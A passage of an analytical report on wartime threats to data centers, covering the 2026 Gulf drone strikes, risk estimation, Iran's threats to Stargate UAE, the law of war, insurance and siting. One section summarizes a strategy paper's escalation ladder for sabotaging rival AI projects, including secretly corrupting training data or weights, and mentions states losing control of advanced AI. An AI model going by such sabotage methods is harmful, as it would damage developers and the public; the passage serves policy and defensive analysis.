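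A strike that cut power to a training campus would halt the whole job at once, and no other zone could take it over. But the strike would not cut off anyone's access to a bank account, and an operator with a recent checkpoint in another country might lose less than an hour of computation.

Finding replacement chips could be the hardest part of recovery. AWS's customers could move because other regions had room for their websites and databases. An operator that lost 100,000 GPUs would need a comparable cluster elsewhere, and few exist. The Gulf strikes do not show how long finding one would take. They also do not show how well liquid-cooled AI racks survive fire, water and sudden loss of cooling, because AWS has not published an inventory of the equipment it lost.

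The October strikes on Yandex may be a closer comparison, but the company has not disclosed what happened to its supercomputers for training AI.

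## How conflict changes the assessed risk

As of February 27, 2026, no military was known to have struck a data center belonging to one of the largest cloud companies. By March 2, drones had damaged three such data centers. Because war changes the conditions that produced the old record, an assessor who waits for a new one to build up will update the risk assessment too late.

### What changes when a war starts

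Conflict first changes the attacker's intent. In peacetime, a foreign state usually gains more by spying on a rival's data center than by damaging it, and an open attack could start a war. Once the two states are at war, the risk of starting one no longer deters an attack. The attacker also has weapons that no criminal could buy, and its forces are already using them.

Conflict makes sites more likely to fail together, because one campaign can hit a data center, its backup in the next country and the power plant that serves both. Communications may fail too. Kahn reports that 17 submarine cables through the Red Sea carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. In March 2026, the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz were in conflict zones at the same time. An operator that plans to copy its data abroad once a crisis starts is relying on cables like these.

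Repairs slow down as well, because contractors leave, ships stay away and owners put off replacing equipment.

Because risk is a product of likelihood, vulnerability and consequence, these changes multiply. All figures in the table are illustrative.

| Factor | Peace | War | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attempt in a year | 0.1% | 20% | 200 times |
| Chance that the attempt succeeds | 20% | 60% | 3 times |
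| Loss if it succeeds | $300 million | $900 million | 3 times |
| Expected loss per year | $60,000 | $108 million | 1,800 times |

The loss triples here because the backup site may also be down and repairs take longer. An assessor who raised only the likelihood would estimate the risk at $12 million a year, a ninth of the correct figure.

A yearly review is too slow for changes this large, since AWS's customers had only 17 hours between the first impact and the loss of a second UAE zone. An operator can decide in advance how to respond to each event. If a state within range of the site goes to war, the operator copies its checkpoints and essential data to another continent. If that state names the company as a target, the operator sends home everyone the site can run without. After the first hit on any data center in the region, the operator moves its workloads elsewhere before anyone has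 confirmed the cause. A ceasefire should lower the risk estimate more slowly than the war raised it, since the weapons remain.

### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the group of past cases from which an assessor takes a frequency. Suppose the class is data centers in peacetime, with an illustrative 10,000 site-years and no military strike. The highest yearly risk that fits this record at 95% confidence is

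1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%. This figure is reasonable for a site in a country at peace. It has no bearing on a site within range of a state at war that has named it, because the class contains no such sites.

Even for peacetime, the bound is probably too low because the calculation treats the 10,000 site-years as independent. They might come from 500 sites over 20 years. If one war would threaten all 500 sites at once, the record amounts to 20 independent years, and the upper bound rises to about 14% a year.

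An assessor of a site in a war zone can start with the Gulf strikes, which damaged four data centers in the roughly 40 days before the ceasefire. The share of sites damaged depends on which sites the assessor counts (the numbers of sites are illustrative).

| Reference class | Sites | Damaged | Share in 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centers in the Gulf states that Iran attacked | 200 | 4 | 2% |
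| Large data centers in the UAE and Bahrain | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Sites with AWS equipment in the UAE and Bahrain | 8 | 4 | 50% |

A count of 4 out of 40 is consistent with a risk of about 3% to 24%. The estimate varies more with the choice of reference class, from 2% to 50%. The narrowest class looks the most relevant to Amazon but exaggerates the risk, because it is drawn around the victims after the fact and nobody would have chosen it on February 27. An equally narrow class would mislead Amazon's competitors, whose own records in the region would show no strikes. An assessor should write down several classes before looking at the results and report the whole range. The count may also be too low, since Bahrain reported another fire at an unnamed facility on April 5.

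In the middle row, the risk per day was more than 3,000 times the peacetime upper bound. A site within range also carries some of this risk before any war. If the chance of war is an illustrative 3% a year and the chance of damage in a war is 10%, the site's yearly risk is 0.3%, ten times the peacetime upper bound.

In March, Sam Winter-Levy predicted that attacks on data centers would become more common and spread beyond the Middle East, Kahn reported. Ukraine's strikes on Yandex seven months later fit that prediction, though Ukraine and Russia were already at war and attacking each other's infrastructure.

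### Iran's list and the threat to Stargate UAE

On March 31, the Revolutionary Guards threatened 18 companies, including Cisco, Oracle, Nvidia and the Emirati AI company G42, calling them "legitimate targets," according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026). In a video a few days later, the Iranian military spokesman Ebrahim Zolfaghari promised that if the United States attacked Iran's power plants, Iran would retaliate with the "complete and utter annihilation" of energy and information technology sites in Israel and of similar companies in the region with American shareholders.

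The video linked his threat to Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi whose partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. His quoted words did not name the campus, but the video cut to a satellite image of the construction site, with a caption claiming that nothing could be hidden from Iran. The image is weak evidence that Iran has good intelligence, because a building site of that size is easy to find. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) dates the video to April 3 and argues that the threat was more than rhetoric, because Iran had already struck commercial data centers.

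A state's threat against a site is evidence of a coming attack to the extent that the state is more likely to name sites it will attack than sites it won't. Suppose a state will attack five of 200 possible targets and names 40, including four of the five. A named site then has a 10% chance of attack, four times the average, and an unnamed one has about 0.6%. Most named sites are still never attacked, and one of the five attacks hits a site the state didn't name.

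The first Gulf strikes came more than a week before Iranian media published a list of technology targets, so the lack of a published list was poor evidence that sites were safe. A list of buildings should raise the assessed risk more than a list of companies, because whoever compiled it has at least located the buildings. Small Wars Journal cites a finding by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that Iran had expanded its targets to 29 technology facilities in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE.

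Threats also serve other purposes. This one was meant to discourage an attack on power plants, and it could frighten investors at almost no cost to Iran. But a state that makes a conditional threat in public loses credibility if the condition is met and it does nothing, so the assessor should estimate the two cases separately. If the chance of a US attack on the plants were 30%, and Iran would then strike the campus with a probability of 40% but otherwise only 2%, the total would be

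0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.134

or about 13%. News of an attack on the plants would raise the estimate to 40% at once, and a settlement would lower it to 2%. A ceasefire took hold within days of the video, apparently before the condition was met, so the fact that the campus was spared does not show that Iran was bluffing.

### Military use of commercial clouds and the law of war

The Pentagon's cloud contract and its command networks run on the same commercial infrastructure that serves banks and ride-hailing apps, according to Kahn. News organizations reported that the US military used Anthropic's model Claude, which runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets during the strikes on Iran. FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) concludes that the boundary between civilian computing and military command "has effectively vanished."

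The law of war applies to particular objects, and that sentence describes an industry, though an attacker's lawyers might still quote it. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a lawful target only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the protocol, but lawyers widely regard this test as binding on all states.

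A data hall that processes targeting data for an army at war would very probably meet the test. A hall whose owner merely has a military contract elsewhere would not, and there is no public evidence that any military used the buildings Iran hit. The cases in between divide lawyers:

- If a few racks do military work in a building full of civilian servers, one view is that the whole building becomes a military objective. Another is that the attacker must aim only at the military part if it can be separated, for example by a cyberattack.
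- If a data center has no military customers but earns money that helps pay for a war, the US government's position is that such "war-sustaining" objects can be lawful targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross and many other lawyers reject this. The American view would leave American data centers more exposed.
- If a campus trains a model that an army might use one day, the case turns on "purpose," which means intended future use. A firm plan to deploy the model would count for much more than the possibility that someone might.

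The rule of proportionality forbids attacks, even on lawful targets, that are expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers generally count deaths that an attacker could foresee, such as those of patients in a hospital that loses its systems. Many would give little or no weight to a day without banking apps, so an outage affecting millions of people may hardly matter legally.

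An owner can put military work in a separate building. This makes that building a clearer target and gives the others stronger legal protection, but the protection only helps against an attacker who knows about the separation and obeys the law. Legal status therefore justifies lowering the estimated risk a little at most.

### Sabotage between AI rivals

A state might also attack a data center to stop the AI project inside it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this threat already restrains the leading powers. Its premise is that a state with far more capable AI could dominate its rivals, or could lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Rivals would not accept either outcome and would disable the project before it succeeded. Each state expects this, so none should make an outright bid for dominance. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured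 AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Spies read a developer's messages and learn what it is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt training data or weights, or make GPUs fail more often, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the cooling or a nearby power plant.
4. Missiles or drones destroy data centers or the power plants that supply them.
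5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary because less escalatory steps would work. They also doubt that a state could protect its data centers. They write that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles, and that an underground one could take three to five times as long to build and bring total spending to several hundred billion dollars. An underground data center would also be hard to cool and expand, and insiders could still sabotage it.

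If stability depends on each side being able to disable the other's AI projects, a campus that no state could damage would be a provocation. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest formal understandings not to build such fortifications, comparable to the 1972 treaty that limited defenses against nuclear missiles. They still want strong protection of weights against terrorists and other rogue actors. But a two-person rule or an exit search that stops a thief also obstructs a foreign saboteur, so an owner can't easily protect against theft without also protecting against sabotage.

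Critics object that a state may not know when to act. A satellite can show a new campus but not a better algorithm, and a training run for a dangerous model may look like any other from outside, so a state could strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that most AI companies are easy to spy on, and that the threat of sabotage gives rivals leverage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems could one day carry out the inspections and report only whether a site complies, which would protect trade secrets. Such inspections would help with declared sites but do little about a project that a government hides, and better security at AI companies would make the spying harder.

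Escalation may be the more serious problem. The state under attack might treat a strike on its most valuable industrial site as the start of a war, particularly if it believed its rival was about to gain a decisive lead. Outside an armed conflict, a strike to prevent a future danger would also be hard to justify as self-defense under the UN Charter. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states should make the escalation ladder clear in advance, develop cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles, and build data centers far from cities. These measures would reduce misunderstandings and casualties, but a state can still retaliate against an attack it clearly understands.

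Developers could also spread their computing over many sites. If one campus does all the training, destroying it stops the project until the developer finds other chips. If ten equal sites share the work and an attacker destroys three, a 100-day run would take about 143 days, ignoring delays from slower links between sites. Copies of the weights would survive in either case. To stop the distributed run, the attacker would need either more strikes, which increases the risk of war, or covert sabotage that spreads through the shared software. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents inspections as useful if AI comes to need less centralized computing, but inspectors would then have many more places to check.

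The nuclear comparison is also weaker than the name implies. A country can't recover from a full nuclear exchange in a few years, while a developer with money and a saved model checkpoint can rebuild. Sabotage would therefore only delay the developer, and the rival would have to keep repeating it.

The attacks of 2026 showed that states will strike commercial data centers, but they do not settle the dispute, because neither Iran nor Ukraine is known to have been trying to stop a particular AI project. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, cite Iran's drones as one example of how a state could weaken a rival's AI. Their model treats electricity, water, chips, data and skilled workers as separate targets, which suggests that an attacker who can't reach the data hall may go after the water supply or the staff. The model does not estimate how likely an attack is.

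### Far from the front

A war in the Gulf barely changes the chance that a missile will hit a data center in Iowa. Written testimony for an April 2026 US House hearing, which includes statements by Visner (2026) and Mark Montgomery, supports this. Montgomery, a retired admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, thought Russia and China were more likely to use cyberattacks than missiles against the US homeland.

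Such attacks can have physical effects. The FBI and other agencies warned in April that Iran was targeting industrial control systems in the US and causing disruption and financial losses, according to Montgomery's testimony. Data centers use similar controllers for pumps, chillers and switchgear. Operators should keep these controllers off the internet and practice running the cooling by hand.

A war can also inspire people who take no orders from either side. After US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the Department of Homeland Security issued a public bulletin about a heightened threat in the United States. The department judged that extremists would be more likely to turn to violence on their own if Iran's leaders issued a religious ruling calling for it. A bulletin like this doesn't identify particular buildings, so it can't justify closing a site, but it gives owners a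 specific event to watch for. An owner might respond by checking cameras, moving patrols to the substation and reminding staff how to report a threat.

States also hire people who may care little about the war. In March 2024, men hired to act on behalf of Russia's Wagner Group set fire to a warehouse in east London that held aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. The attack needed little more than fuel and a way to reach the building. Background checks on employees and searches for extremist views wouldn't find such people. The defenses are the same as for any arsonist, such as better protection for construction sites and outdoor equipment.

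Proxies also make it harder to tell who is behind an incident. Montgomery describes a network of SIM cards in the New York area that the Secret Service dismantled in September 2025. Officials said it could have shut down the city's phone service, including calls to emergency services. They thought the network was probably criminal but might have had links to a state. A data center that reports its alarms over the mobile network therefore has another reason to have a second route for them.

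War also increases the pressure that a state can put on employees. Hendrycks and colleagues list "extorted insiders" among the people who could sabotage AI projects. For example, a hostile country's security service may call an engineer whose parents live there. This is a less direct form of the pressure that the Northern Bank's managers faced.

Excluding staff by nationality would punish many innocent people and miss citizens who have relatives abroad or have been paid by a hostile state. It would also discourage employees from reporting attempts to coerce them, and those reports are the best warning the company could get. It is better to promise in advance that no one will lose their job for making a report, temporarily move the affected employee to work without access to model weights, and bring in the FBI or its local equivalent. Two-person integrity also helps because it applies to everyone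 and lets a coerced employee truthfully say that nobody can get access alone.

### War exclusions and the price of insurance

Ordinary property policies usually exclude war, because a war can damage many insured buildings at once. Suppose an insurer covers 50 data centers for $1 billion each, and each has a 0.3% chance of destruction a year. The expected loss is $150 million a year. If the losses were independent, the chance of losing five or more sites in one year would be about one in two million. But if the whole risk comes from a 3% chance of a war that destroys a tenth of the sites, the insurer faces a 3% chance of losing $5 billion and would need far more capital for the same expected loss.

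Owners can buy separate cover for war or political violence, but the price rises with the assessed risk. At a risk of 0.3% a year, the expected annual loss is $3 million for every $1 billion insured. At the Gulf example's 10% risk over 40 days, it would be $100 million for those 40 days, before the insurer added its costs and profit. Owners therefore need to buy cover before a crisis and check how quickly the insurer can cancel it. Ship insurers commonly keep the right to cancel war cover at a few days' notice.

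Insurance coverage may depend as much on who caused the damage as on its size. A drone attack that burns a generator yard might count as an act of war if an army launched it, terrorism if a militant group did, and vandalism if a neighbor did. Under a 2002 law, the US government shares large terrorism losses with insurers, but only after the Treasury Secretary certifies the attack as terrorism. If a proxy carried out the attack, the owner and insurer could spend years arguing over who was behind it. An owner should compare the wording of all its policies to find attacks that none of them covers.

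Insurance protects the company's finances, but it can't replace a second site. Even a full payout would not recover lost data or move the owner up the queue for transformers.

### Where to build

Before the war, the Gulf was one of the most attractive places to build data centers. President Trump's tour of the region in May 2025 produced more than $2 trillion in investment pledges, and Amazon committed $5 billion to an AI hub in Saudi Arabia. These pledges predate the strikes, so they don't show that investors accept the new risk. In the first weeks of the war, Kahn judged that the region still had the advantages of cheap energy, ample funding and location.

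Investors might stay in the Gulf because the expected loss from war can be smaller than the savings. For example, if the chance of war is 3% a year and a war has a 10% chance of destroying all $3 billion of a site's hardware, the expected loss is $9 million a year. If the site saves its owner $100 million a year, the savings outweigh that loss unless the chance of war exceeds about one in three a year. This calculation leaves out lost customers, injured staff and outages at sites that were never hit. It also values a unique training cluster at its replacement cost, which a government that depended on the cluster would dispute.

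At a 3% annual risk of war, the chance of at least one war during a data center's 15-year life is about 37%. Because the building can't be moved if the estimate changes, the owner should plan for a war from the start. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said that companies determined to build in the Middle East might need missile defense for their data centers. A cheaper approach is to train the most important models elsewhere and use such a region for inference, which another region can take over if there is spare capacity.

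Distance gives air defenses more chances to stop a drone, which needs almost 11 hours to cover 2,000 kilometers at 184 kilometers an hour. But Ukrainian drones reached Yandex despite Russia's size. A remote site like those Hendrycks and colleagues recommend also protects the public more than it protects the campus.

Concentrating data centers in one region is risky even far from any fighting. The United States has more than 4,000 data centers, over 300 of them in Northern Virginia, according to *Rep. Subramanyam Introduces Bill to Protect Homes and Property Near Data Centers*, a statement from a Virginia congressman's office. In October 2025, a fault in one AWS region disrupted banks, airlines and messaging apps for less than a day and may have cost billions of dollars. Montgomery warned that sabotage would have caused a longer disruption. Spreading services across distant regions would limit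 the damage from both faults and sabotage.

### Whether to designate data centers as critical infrastructure

Governments can help operators prepare by treating data centers as critical infrastructure. The UK did this in September 2024 and promised operators priority access to its security agencies and a dedicated team of officials to coordinate the response to incidents.

Data centers fall partly under information technology and partly under communications, two of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors in the United States. At the House hearing on April 29, 2026, Representative Andy Ogles complained that this arrangement leaves unclear which agency should assess the risk or lead the response to an attack. CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers* reports that three of the four witnesses favored some form of separate treatment. Robert Mayer of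 the trade group USTelecom saw a benefit in a coordinating council for data centers. Montgomery suggested a single sector for data centers and cloud providers, and Visner agreed. Scott Algeier, who runs an information-sharing group for technology companies, took no position but said that data centers were already part of the discussions.

Montgomery was more cautious in his written testimony than at the hearing. In the testimony, he called for space systems to become the 17th sector, but for data centers he asked only that CISA explain where they fit in the existing sectors.

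A week later, Representative Suhas Subramanyam introduced the *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act* (2026). It would give the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to identify the data centers that should count as critical infrastructure and to send Congress a strategy for defending them. The department would also have to consider power lines, substations, water supplies and nearby homes. Subramanyam said that some of his constituents live within 100 feet of a data center and that data centers had become targets in Ukraine and the Middle East. Picking out individual sites makes more sense than giving all 4,000 the same status, since the loss of most of them would harm few people besides their owners and customers. The list would need careful protection because it would be useful to an attacker. Like Cotton's counter-drone bill, Subramanyam's bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless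 Congress passes it first.

In August, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a wider AI sector that would include models, weights, chips and data centers, with CISA in charge of cyber threats. Designation as critical infrastructure gives companies access to threat intelligence, security software and help after an incident, often free (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expected at least the most advanced models to be designated eventually, but predicted that agencies would fight over which one would lead.

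These benefits would be most useful for warning, since an owner can't know from public sources that a foreign service has begun to study its site. They don't include guards, barriers or permission to stop a drone, and their value depends on whether the agency has people to provide them. *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reported in November that CISA had lost about a third of its workforce and reduced its help to infrastructure operators. The agency still had no confirmed director, though the Senate had scheduled a hearing for the nominee, a Palantir executive, on November 19. CISA was also missing from a new White House task force on AI. Experts interviewed for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

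Money is another limit. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for at least $500 billion more for AI computing by 2030 and $2 billion more for cyber and physical defenses. Dividing the $2 billion among 4,000 data centers would give each $500,000, a tenth of the illustrative drone-defense crew's annual cost. If the money went only to the 50 most important sites, each would get $40 million, enough for spare transformers, concrete shelters and a second set of network routes at many of them.
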